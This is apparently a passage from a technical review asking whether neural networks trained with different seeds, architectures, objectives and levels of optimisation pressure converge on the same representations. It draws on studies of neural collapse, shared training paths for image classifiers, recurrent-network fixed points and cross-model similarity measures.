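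The tool's own objective also affects how well features recur across seeds. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared several tools on one small language model. For each feature from one seed, they found the most similar feature from another seed, then averaged these similarities. One kind of tool, a transcoder, imitates a layer's calculation using sparse features. Its average similarity was 0.81 when its objective was to match each layer's output, but 0.44 when its objective was to preserve the model's final predictions. The network was the same in both cases, so the lower figure can't mean that it lacked stable features. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition.

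High recurrence can also be misleading. *Archetypal* autoencoders, a variant that can use only certain directions, seemed to solve the problem, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their stability to a shared starting point. As a better control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so most of the recurrence in the trained model depended on what it had learned. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well on the random model, so a plausible description is not evidence that a feature is reproducible.

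All these comparisons hold the network fixed. To find out whether separately trained networks contain the same features, researchers would need several networks and several autoencoders for each, trained with different seeds. They would also have to match features by the inputs that activate them, since a direction in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. The baseline would be the agreement between autoencoders trained on the same network. If two autoencoders share 30 per cent of their features when trained on the same network and 30 per cent when trained on different ones, retraining the network has added no detectable instability. A drop to 10 per cent across networks would show that retraining had added some.

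### Why agreement between seeds needs another explanation

With enough runs, a seed comparison can show that chance has very little effect on one property, such as the training loss, and a large effect on another, such as the rule a model uses to form questions. As in the one-weight example, the comparison can't show why the runs agree.

The reconvergence of the larger Pythia models illustrates the difficulty. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that language models that matched the text distribution perfectly would all make the same predictions. If the larger models are approaching that state, their agreement comes from the objective and the data, and changing either would move the endpoint. The balanced weights in the two-weight model would agree across seeds just as well, but they stayed balanced when the labels changed.

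Disagreement between seeds also needs careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues changed the mix of statements that their question-forming models learned to copy, but kept the questions ambiguous. When more of the statements had a structure that favoured the correct rule, more seeds learned that rule, though some still learned the simpler one even when all the statements had such a structure. Which rule a particular model learned depended on chance, but the data affected how likely models were to learn each one, an effect that varying only the seed would not have revealed.

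## What happens when the architecture changes?

Runs that differ only in their seed share an architecture, so the architecture could be the reason they agree. Researchers can test this by training several architectures on the same task. This experiment covers only part of the crossed design because it doesn't vary the objective.

### Image classifiers on a common path

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The configurations combined six architectures (two of them small and large versions of the same design), three optimisers, several batch sizes and ten seeds. Some also used weight decay or random alterations to the images. They saved each network about 70 times during training, producing 151,407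 snapshots.

Different architectures have different weights, so Mao and colleagues compared predictions instead. Each snapshot assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training photographs. Since the ten must add up to 1, nine of them are enough, and 450,000 numbers describe the snapshot completely. The Bhattacharyya distance between two snapshots with probabilities p and q is

distance = −(average over photographs of ln(sum over labels y of √(p(y) × q(y))))

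It is zero if the probabilities are identical and, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't depend on the order of the networks. For the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.067.

Mao and colleagues call one point in this space ignorance. It gives all ten labels a probability of 0.1, and standard initial weights put nearly every network close to it. Another point, called truth, gives every correct label a probability of 1. A network's distance from truth is half its training loss, so a network gets closer to truth as its loss falls. Ignorance and truth are 1.15 apart, and every run ended within 0.02 of truth except those that still misclassified more than 10 per cent of the training photographs.

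Two networks that are both within 0.02 of the truth can't be more than 0.04 apart, so their agreement on the training photographs follows from both fitting the labels. If, for each photograph, one network gave a probability of 0.96 to one label and another gave 0.96 to a different label, they would be about 1.8 apart, assuming that each spread the remaining probability evenly over the other labels.

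More surprisingly, the networks' snapshots on the path between ignorance and truth lay close to a thin, curved surface, even though 450,000 dimensions were available. This surface is the "same low-dimensional manifold". A three-dimensional map captured 76 per cent of the "stress", a measure of how well a map preserves the distances between snapshots, and a 50-dimensional map captured 98 per cent. In a smaller experiment with three architectures on ImageNet, a three-dimensional map captured about 84 per cent.

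Mao and colleagues could build a similar map from just four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions early and late in training. They suggest that the paths look alike because all the networks learn the same easy photographs first and the same difficult ones last.

Networks can lie on a common surface and still take different paths across it. Because some networks learn faster than others, Mao and colleagues compared paths by matching snapshots that had made equal progress towards the truth. Among networks that reached zero training error, the paths grouped mainly by architecture. Optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, and weight decay made little difference. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, formed one group. Fully connected networks and vision transformers (Transformers that process an image as a set of patches)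 formed another. Each group was only about 0.1 across. The large version of the residual network followed nearly the same path as the small one, but faster.

The architectures differed much more on new photographs.

| Architecture | Median error on training photographs | Median error on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| Vision transformer | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| Small residual network | 0.6% | 17.6% |
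| All-convolutional network | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (another convolutional design) | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Large residual network | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Networks of the same architecture tended to make similar mistakes on these photographs. The snapshots still lay near a low-dimensional surface, but three dimensions captured only 63 per cent of the stress. The weights showed no low-dimensional structure, even for a single configuration trained with different seeds.

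The selection of networks also makes agreement more likely. Mao and colleagues started with 3,120 configurations and dropped about a quarter that failed to train, including a disproportionate number of vision transformers and large residual networks. The common path they found therefore describes only networks that trained successfully.

### Why the task explains the common path

A network that can fit any set of labels could in principle reach any point in the space of predictions, so limited flexibility can't explain why networks pass through so little of it during training. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue that the task is the cause. They noticed that linear models trained on CIFAR-10 follow paths similar to those of deep networks, and linear models are simple enough to analyse exactly.

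In a linear model, the errors on the training examples can be split into independent patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

error left after t steps = (1 − αλ)ᵗ × starting error

The learning rate is α, and λ measures how strongly the inputs vary along a given pattern. With α = 0.5, ten training steps leave 0.1 per cent of the error along a pattern where λ is 1, 60 per cent where λ is 0.1, and 95 per cent where λ is 0.01. The inputs therefore determine the order in which the model learns the patterns. In real images, text and sound, λ falls steeply from one pattern to the next, and Mao and colleagues call such data sloppy. A few patterns account for most of the movement during training.

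The starting error is the difference between the target and the model's first prediction. If the initial weights are small, the error nearly equals the target, so every run starts with nearly the same errors and follows nearly the same path. Larger initial weights spread the paths out. In the analysis, the targets determine the leading dimensions of the surface and the initial weights determine the minor ones, which grow as training continues.

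The common path is therefore evidence of shared data and labels. All the networks in the 2023 experiment saw the same photographs with the same labels, so the experiment couldn't show that the path or its endpoint would stay the same under a different objective. The linear analysis shows that two objectives can produce surfaces of the same shape but opposite endpoints. If we reverse the sign of every target, the formula for the spread of errors doesn't change, because the targets appear in it only as products of pairs. But a model that would have learned to predict 4 now learns to predict −4, as in the earlier example with one weight.

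In the 2023 experiments, Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, which took them to very different parts of the space of predictions. When these networks then trained on the correct labels, they soon joined the usual path. This suggests that the path attracts networks even from distant starting points, as long as the labels are correct. But changing the labels had been enough to send the networks elsewhere in the first stage of training.

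It is less clear how much the shared start matters. In 2023, Mao and colleagues named both the structure of the data and the common start near ignorance as causes. They tested this by training networks on artificial data. Ten dimensions captured 87 per cent of the stress when all the networks started near ignorance and 85 per cent when they started from ten different places, even for inputs without the steep fall in λ. In 2025, however, Mao and colleagues cited the earlier work as showing that paths from very unusual starting points are not low-dimensional. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as low-dimensional, since in the linear analysis the number of dimensions rises gradually with the size of the initial weights.

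Extending the analysis from linear models to deep networks also relies on analogy. A map built from linear models alone placed the deep networks fairly well, but nobody derived the deep networks' paths. For models that process their inputs differently, as different architectures do, the analysis predicts a low-dimensional surface only if λ falls quickly for each model. Mao and colleagues infer that λ falls quickly for the deep networks but did not measure it.

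### Language models of three architectures

Similar evidence exists for language models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared Transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. These two read text in order and carry forward a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. The researchers trained six models of each architecture with the same six seeds, so models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. They also examined existing Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including the Pythia models. In total they analysed over 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 words in sentences that didn't appear in the models' training data.

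For each word, they recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. They then tested how well a weighted sum of three simple statistics could reproduce these numbers:

- how common the word is
- how often it follows the four words before it in a large collection of text
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words, according to a separate list of word vectors.

The weights went through the same three phases in every model. First, word frequency came to dominate. Then its influence fell while that of the four preceding words grew. Finally, all the weights levelled off. The timing varied, and larger models moved further from word frequency than smaller ones.

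The three statistics explained the most variance in the models' predictions early in training, when the influence of word frequency peaked. They then accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. This share later fell, though it never dropped below 50 per cent after the first steps of training. The highest figure therefore describes models that have learned little more than which words are common. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models with different seeds also agreed most closely at this stage.

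Comparing the models directly gives better evidence that different architectures produce similar models. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities from any two of the 18 newly trained models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed. The three statistics alone probably can't account for this. If they explained 70 per cent of the variance in each of two models in the same way, and the rest were unrelated, the correlation would be only 0.7. The models must have shared something else, such as an ability to use longer contexts.

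The evidence on architecture is limited, despite the number of checkpoints. Only 12 of the models were not Transformers, and each had fewer than 170 million weights. They trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Pythia models' training data, so the comparison would have missed differences that appear later in training.

The training data also differed only mildly between models. Some models learned from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and others from the Pile, a more diverse collection, but word statistics from either collection fitted the models almost equally well.

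Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest, perhaps decisive, influence on the phases. This is plausible, since word frequency is the best basis for prediction before a model can use context, and short sequences of words are the easiest context to learn. But every model in the study had this same objective, so the study couldn't test the suggestion. A model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides would probably also start with word frequency, but it would be less likely to pass through a phase dominated by the four preceding words. The BERT checkpoints from the earlier comparison of seeds start too late to test this.

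### Recurrent networks and the level of description

Whether architectures agree can also depend on how closely we compare them. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds for each combination. One architecture was a plain recurrent network, and the other three had gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. The activation function was either ReLU or tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1.

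The first analysis compared the geometry of the networks' activity. Its main score measures how closely two networks' responses to the same inputs match after the best linear alignment. In all three tasks, the networks fell into groups by architecture and by activation function, so by this measure the endpoint depended on the architecture. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity measure, gave similar results.

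They then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged, or nearly so, while the input is constant. (A stable fixed point here attracts the activity of a trained network, not its weights during training.) In the first task, a network receives three streams of occasional +1s and −1s and has to keep track of the latest value in each. The trained networks stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point, with the eight points arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the activity to the right corner when an input changed.

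To compare these arrangements, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point, recorded where it went, and made a table of the probabilities of moving from one fixed point to another. The table doesn't record the size or shape of the cube, so a stretched or flattened cube can give the same table. The tables were very similar across all the architectures. The other two tasks required different arrangements, which the researchers compared in a similar way.

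| Task | Fixed points | Differences in arrangement between architectures | Differences between activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember three values | Eight stable points with unstable ones between them | Very small | Very small |
| Produce a wave of a requested frequency | One for each frequency, at the centre of a circular path | None that were systematic | None that were systematic |
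| Add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other | An approximate line, along which the network keeps the running total | Weak | Clear |

A closer look at the adding task showed that the architectures again differed, with plain networks keeping the total using a single direction of activity and gated networks spreading it over many. So both have a line of fixed points, but they move along it differently.

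Networks generally appear more alike when they are described more coarsely, and they all match if the description is only that they solve the task. The task also forces some of the finer agreement, because a network that must hold any of eight combinations for an unknown time needs eight states that stay fixed or change very slowly. Researchers should therefore choose a level of description at which networks that solve the task could still differ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were less than 10 per cent of the total in the memory task, but they may have been the ones that disagreed most.

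The arrangement of fixed points was similar across architectures but clearly different across tasks, with a cube in one task, separate points in another and a line in the third. The inputs changed along with the objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect. Still, it suggests that the arrangement depends heavily on what the networks were trained to do.

### What agreement between architectures rules out

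If different architectures agree when trained on the same objective, that rules out the architecture as the cause of the agreement, but only for the architectures tested and the property measured. The objective, the data, the labels, the learning rule and the starting point remain possible causes unless the experiment varies them too, as the 2023 study of image classifiers did with the optimiser. In the second invented result for the crossed design, the two architectures agreed closely under each objective, but changing the objective changed the results for both.

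Different architectures may agree under one objective but not under another. For example, adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, may make different architectures more alike than ordinary training does.

Each architecture could have its own endpoint whatever the task, so a difference between architectures doesn't show that the endpoint depends on the objective. The geometry of activity in recurrent networks may be an example. In the adding task, the geometry of trained ReLU networks was more like that of untrained ReLU networks than that of trained tanh networks. If training changes the geometry so little, changing the objective may not change it much either. The geometry may therefore be less sensitive to the objective than the fixed points are, even though the fixed points were largely the same across architectures and the geometry was not.

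## What happens when the objective changes?

From slightest to most drastic, a researcher can keep every label and score the network's answers with a different formula, give the same images new labels, or train the network in another way altogether. An endpoint that stays the same under a new formula may still move when the labels change, so each kind of change needs its own test. Finding the same endpoint after a slight change is weaker evidence that networks converge whatever their objective than finding it after a drastic one.

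### A new loss formula with the same labels

Image classifiers usually learn with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Three common alternatives use the same labels:

- Squared error penalises the squared distance between the network's raw outputs and fixed targets.
- Label smoothing softens the targets. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others.
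- Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, so that training concentrates on images the network still gets wrong. With γ = 3, an image with p = 0.9 keeps only a thousandth of its cross-entropy loss.

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, found that all four losses lead to the same arrangement in the last hidden layer, known as neural collapse. The activations for all the training images of a class converge to the class's mean. The K class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible, so every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). With three classes, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and the cosine is −0.5. With ten classes, it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. The output weights for each class also line up with its mean, so the network in effect assigns each image to the class with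 the nearest mean.

The cosine follows from the symmetry. If K arrows of length 1 add up to zero and each pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(K − 1)

The squared length can't be negative, so no arrangement has a lower average cosine.

To explain why different losses lead there, Zhou and colleagues analyse a simplified model that treats the last layer's activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any activations. Cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss all treat the wrong labels alike, and the lowest value each can reach depends only on the gap between the output for the correct label and the outputs for the wrong ones. Weight decay penalises large activations and weights, and the evenly spread arrangement gives every class the same gap with the smallest penalty. (Squared error needs a separate proof,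 which earlier work had supplied.) For most of these losses, the simplified model also has no other minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. For focal loss, the proof covers only the region where the correct label has a probability of at least 0.21.

The theorem requires classes of equal size, more units in the last layer than classes, and some weight decay. Language models violate the first two conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and there are usually many more possible tokens than units in the last layer. Without weight decay, the activations and weights tend to grow without limit under cross-entropy and many other losses, so this common endpoint depends on weight decay, which is part of the learning rule.

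In practice, the network must also be large and train for a long time. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers of four widths for up to 800 passes through the data. In the widest networks, all the measures of collapse fell close to zero under every loss, and accuracy on new photographs was nearly the same. Smaller networks and shorter runs showed clear differences between losses. Zhou and colleagues compared average accuracies over three seeds and did not use an equivalence test, so "nearly the same" has no stated margin.

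Later work found that networks trained with different losses still differ after 800 passes. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained networks of standard width on three sets of photographs. The networks trained with label smoothing collapsed faster and further than those trained with cross-entropy. They also made fewer errors on new photographs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes a limit that a finite run only approaches. But a developer who stops training at a fixed step will get different networks from different losses, and the difference in confidence matters to anyone who relies on the networks' predicted probabilities.

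We also can't infer much about other images from neural collapse on the training images. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that collapse doesn't occur in the activations for test data, and they point out that some losses are designed to prevent it and preserve differences between images of the same class.

Even when neural collapse is complete, the labels determine which images are grouped together. Suppose the training photographs in the animal-and-background experiment show ten animals on ten backgrounds, with every combination equally common. After complete collapse, a network that names animals and a network that names backgrounds both have ten class means with pairwise cosines of −0.11. But the first network puts all cows in one place, and the second puts everything on grass in one place. Their CKA on the training photographs would be exactly 0, because the animal in a photograph is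 unrelated to the background. Two networks trained on the same labels with different losses would have a CKA of 1. The class means therefore form the same shape under all these objectives.

### A different task on the same images

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used artificial images to test the effect of new labels. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour. In the training images, knowing one of these features didn't help to predict another.

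For each network, the researchers made a table of how differently it responded to every pair of images. They measured the similarity between two networks as the correlation between their tables. Networks trained on the same task were much more alike than networks trained on different tasks, and sharing an architecture mattered little by comparison. The average similarity was 0.62 for two networks trained to name shapes and 0.41 for two trained to name textures. It was also 0.62 for two untrained networks, so learning to name textures made networks less alike.

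Networks trained on different tasks were also less similar to each other than to untrained networks. We would expect the reverse if training moved all networks toward a common endpoint. The result is consistent with networks starting from similar representations and moving in a different direction for each task. Similarly, if two people leave the same crossroads and walk one mile, one north and one east, they end up 1.4 miles apart but only one mile from where they started.

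However, the networks kept some of the information they had represented before training. Hermann and Lampinen trained simple classifiers to read each feature from the networks' activations. After a network was trained, the feature it had to name was easier to read than before, unless it had already been perfectly readable. The other two became harder to read but stayed above chance. The tasks therefore changed how easily each feature could be read more than which features could be read.

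When more than one feature predicts the labels, the objective alone doesn't determine which one a network relies on. In another experiment, two features always occurred together (every triangle was red, for example), so either was enough to predict the label. The networks came to represent colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Untrained networks already had the same order, with colour easiest to read and texture hardest. Both architectures behaved this way. Training networks to name shapes on such data would therefore have produced networks that relied mostly on colour, just as the networks in the earlier example learn to recognise grass instead of cows.

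Hermann and Lampinen also found that a similarity score can miss a change of objective. They trained small networks on lists of zeros and ones that contained an easy feature and a difficult one. The representations of networks that learned to report both features scored as very similar to those of networks that learned only the easy one, because the easy feature dominated the score. A researcher who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that the representations don't depend on the objective.

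In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) changed the labels in smaller steps. Each image combined one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours, and both ResNet-18 networks in a pair were trained on the same images. In the first condition, one network predicted the shape and the other the digit. In the second, each predicted two attributes, one of them shared. In the third, both predicted all three. Across ten pairs with different seeds, CKA rose with the number of shared attributes, including on images from other collections.

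This supports the idea that the endpoint depends on the objective, but the number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 to between 80 and 100, and finally to 800. A network trained on 800 classes can ignore fewer distinctions, so having more classes might make networks more alike even if their tasks didn't overlap. Training both networks in a pair to name only the shape would help separate the two effects. If these pairs were as similar as pairs in which both networks name all three attributes, the overlap between tasks would explain the rise in similarity.

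### How much the task matters among existing networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and broke down each model's pattern of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions. One dimension might group images of animals, and another might group images by colour. They scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54, and untrained networks scored close to zero. They conclude that neither architecture, objective nor training data explains which models have widely shared dimensions.

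Their controlled comparisons, which each vary one factor and hold the others roughly constant, give less uniform results. Most of the effects below are measured as the share of variation between models that the factor explains.

| Factor varied | Models | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, among image classifiers | 64 | 7% | No |
| Task, among ResNet-50 networks with the same training images | 23 | 60% | Yes |
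| Matching captions, matching altered images, or both | 9 | 38% | No |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | No |

(Self-supervised training uses images without labels. In the contrastive kind, the network typically learns to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as the same.)

The second row is the cleanest test of the objective because its networks come from Taskonomy, a benchmark with one network for each of many visual tasks, all trained on the same images. The networks that classified objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those with simpler image-processing tasks, such as removing noise, had the least widely shared. The difference between the extremes was 0.125, which is large relative to the median of 0.22 across all 162 models. In the last two rows, the estimated effects are large, but the groups are so small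 that the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

Mahner and colleagues have better support for their claim that no single factor explains all the variation. Their score also measures how far a model conforms to the other models in the set, many of which learned to recognise objects. A network that removes noise may score low because few of the others do anything similar. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set favours models suited to tasks people find useful, so a different set might share different dimensions.

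### Random and opposed labels

The most drastic relabelling assigns labels at random, so nothing in an image predicts its label and the network has to memorise each one. In the simplified model of neural collapse, the minimum has the same shape as with true labels, because that model leaves out the content of the images. Outside this idealised model of the last layer, random labels change a great deal.

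*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared true and random labels in three architectures. With true labels, the inner layers had low rank, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of what their weights did; the rank was much higher with random labels. An alignment in the inner layers appeared early under both kinds of label, but with random labels it disappeared as training went on. Someone who compared the networks only early in training could have mistaken this shared alignment for a common endpoint.

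Random labels can also remove the agreement between seeds. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) followed 20 runs of simple networks on the same inputs with true labels and with shuffled ones. The runs converged to a single endpoint or a tight cluster with true labels, but stayed on separate paths with shuffled labels. Seeds that agree under one objective therefore may not agree under another.

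A network trained on random labels also doesn't keep the representation it started with. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) trained new classifiers for the true labels on several frozen representations. The classifiers did better with random, untrained features than with features learned from random labels, so memorising the wrong labels had made the features less useful for predicting the right ones.

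None of these experiments used opposed objectives, which would be a harder test of an attractor than random ones. But swapping two labels is not enough. Suppose one network learns to tell cats from dogs, and another learns to call every cat a dog and every dog a cat. If we also swap the initial weights of the two output units, the hidden layers of both networks receive identical updates at every step, so the networks learn the same representations but always give opposite answers. A test of the representation needs a second objective that rewards different distinctions between images, or penalises the grouping that the first one produces.

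### A different kind of training

Vision models can also learn without a fixed list of classes, either from captions or by self-supervised training. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 existing models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans. Of these models, 30 were supervised classifiers, 20 were self-supervised and 14 had learned from images and text.

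The title describes the result precisely but is easy to misread. For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues calculated the CKA between every pair of models. Then, for every two datasets, they correlated the two lists of CKA scores. This correlation, which they call consistency, measures whether the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on the other. Two invented cases show how consistency differs from similarity.

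| | CKA of three pairs on the first dataset | CKA of the same pairs on the second | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity falls but keeps its pattern | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 | 1 |
| All pairs are very similar on both | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | −1 |

Consistency, or how well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another, averaged 0.76 across all the models. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest when one model in each pair was a supervised classifier and the other had learned from images and text. The kind of training had the largest influence on consistency, while size had a modest effect and architecture had little. The models trained on images and text resembled each other most. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities changed less between datasets.

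The high consistency could partly come from the choice of models. A correlation tends to be higher when the scores cover a wide range, and the self-supervised group mixed very different methods, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, 12 of the group's 20 models came from just three families of methods. If models from the same family are similar on every dataset and models from different families differ on every dataset, consistency will be high regardless of how self-supervised training affects an individual network.

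Training data also complicates the comparison, because only models that learned from images and text had used the largest datasets, and none of those models had used the standard ImageNet collections. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues picked six models, one for each combination of the three kinds of training and two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. The pattern hardly changed with the architecture, which is further evidence against architecture as the cause. But the six models still had different training data. In a separate comparison of four architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on photographs of places, the choice of data clearly affected consistency.

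*MOSAIC* (2026) directly measured how similar representations are across models that analyse images of human tissue. Sharing a training objective raised similarity by 0.076 and sharing a family of architectures raised it by 0.051, averaged over six groups of models and seven similarity measures. This gap is small, and in one collection of images the two factors overlapped because the only supervised model was also the only purely convolutional one. A cleaner comparison used four models with the same general type of objective. The only two with exactly the same architecture were less alike than the other pairs on several measures. This shows that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee similar representations, but one pair isn't enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

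*Scaling of Wireless Foundation Models via Representation Diversity and Multi-Branch Architectures* (2026), a similar study of radio signals, compared models trained with three self-supervised objectives: reconstructing hidden parts of the signal, matching altered versions of it, and predicting missing parts of the representation. The CKA between models with different objectives ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, depending on the pair and the dataset, and the paper concludes that the objectives don't lead to the same geometry. But two runs with the same objective would probably also score below 1, so the objective may explain only part of the gap.

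## What happens as optimisation pressure grows?

If two objectives lead to different endpoints at one level of optimisation pressure, we can't tell whether more pressure would bring the endpoints together or drive them further apart. Researchers can find out with a sweep, which repeats the comparison at several levels. But "optimisation pressure" can mean at least six things, and increasing some of them doesn't strengthen the objective.

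| What increases | How researchers raise it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Train for longer | Brings runs closer to wherever they are heading |
| Task difficulty | Add outputs or lengthen the memory required | Reduces the range of networks that can do the task |
| Penalty | Give weight decay or a similar term more weight | Weakens the objective relative to the penalty |
| Model size | Add units or layers | Lets the network fit more, but can also change how it learns |
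| Robustness to attack | Train on inputs altered to fool the network | Adds the same demand to every task |
| Reward optimisation | Train harder against a reward | Makes behaviour follow the reward more closely, including its flaws |

### Predictions for a sweep

Researchers could train networks on two opposed objectives, with several seeds for each, at every level of pressure. They could then measure the average distance between networks with different objectives and between networks with the same objective.

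If both objectives lead to the same attractor, the distance between networks trained on different objectives should shrink until it is no larger than the distance between networks trained on the same objective from different seeds. If the objective sets the endpoint, the distance between objectives should grow, or at least settle well above the distance between seeds. If the objective does not determine the property, networks trained from different seeds should continue to differ however much optimisation pressure increases.

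In a sweep over training steps, runs that share their initial weights start out identical, so the distance between networks trained on different objectives must grow at first. Even if the networks eventually converge to the same endpoint, this distance could rise for a while before falling. If the sweep stops early, the temporary rise could look like lasting divergence.

In the earlier one-weight example, raising the strength of the objective, c, from 1 to 9 widens the gap between the two endpoints from 4 to 7.2, while raising the strength of the penalty, λ, from 1 to 9 narrows it from 4 to 0.8. A strong enough penalty makes every objective lead to almost the same endpoint, so researchers need to check at each level of pressure that the networks still learn their tasks.

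The earlier evidence on training steps is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that more steps made networks more alike when only the loss formula differed. But networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels were similar early in training, and more steps removed that similarity.

### The contravariance principle

In a 2024 paper on explanation in neuroscience, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, so any two that succeed are more likely to resemble each other in important ways. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, a network that has to remember one yes-or-no value needs only two distinguishable states, while one that has to remember eight such values needs 256 and must be able to change any value without disturbing the others.

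Adding a demand to a task can only remove solutions, but the ones that remain aren't necessarily closer together. Suppose a task has three solutions, at 0, 0.5 and 1 on some scale. The average distance between two of them is 0.67. If a harder version of the task rules out the middle one, the distance rises to 1. The principle also applies to all the solutions that exist, but gradient descent may find only a few of them, even when the task is easy.

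*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the original principle as informal because the principle doesn't define difficulty or the number of solutions mathematically. The paper offers a precise version for minimal solutions, building on a 2026 result by Nayebi. Under that result, two minimal systems that perform almost as well as possible on the same tasks must have a reversible mapping between them. *Contravariance Theory* adds that this mapping is linear for networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. This is still a looser match than a CKA of 1, because a linear mapping can stretch some directions more than others. Real networks also often have more units than they need, so a theorem about minimal networks may not apply to them.

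If networks become more alike because their task is harder, the objective is causing the convergence, since it sets the task's demands. The principle doesn't predict that networks trained on two different hard tasks will become alike. Each task rules out its own set of networks, and there may be no network left that can do both. Hard tasks could still make networks more alike if the tasks had many demands in common, but then the cause would be the part of the objective that the tasks share.

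### Solution degeneracy in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks as models of the brain, and call the variety of solutions to one task solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested what increases or reduces it. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions, on four tasks:

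- remember the latest +1 or −1 on each of several input channels
- compare two pulses separated by a delay and report which was larger
- produce a wave of a requested frequency
- keep track of a position from a stream of speeds and directions.

Training stopped shortly after a network reached a fixed loss for its task, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues then measured how much the networks differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. To compare behaviour, they made the trials twice as long as in training (or doubled the delay between the pulses) and took the standard deviation of the loss across the 50 networks. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state of activity from recent ones, then compared each pair of rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they used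 the matched distance between the recurrent connections.

| What they increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The usual way of making a task harder was to add channels. In the memory task, going from 3 channels to 32 raised the number of combinations to remember from 8 to about 4.3 billion. Even the longest training run allowed would have contained fewer than a billion time steps, so no network could have learned most of these combinations one by one. It needed a method that also worked for combinations that were not in its training data, which rules out many solutions that would be good enough for eight combinations.

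Adding channels mostly makes a task bigger, so Huang and colleagues also made the pulse task harder in two other ways. One was to lengthen the delay, and the other was to require the size of the difference between the pulses as well as which was larger. Both changes made the networks' dynamics and behaviour more alike and their weights less alike. The second also gave the networks' activity additional lines of fixed points. Their dynamics therefore converged more closely, but on a different arrangement from before, which is what we would expect if the objective determines the arrangement.

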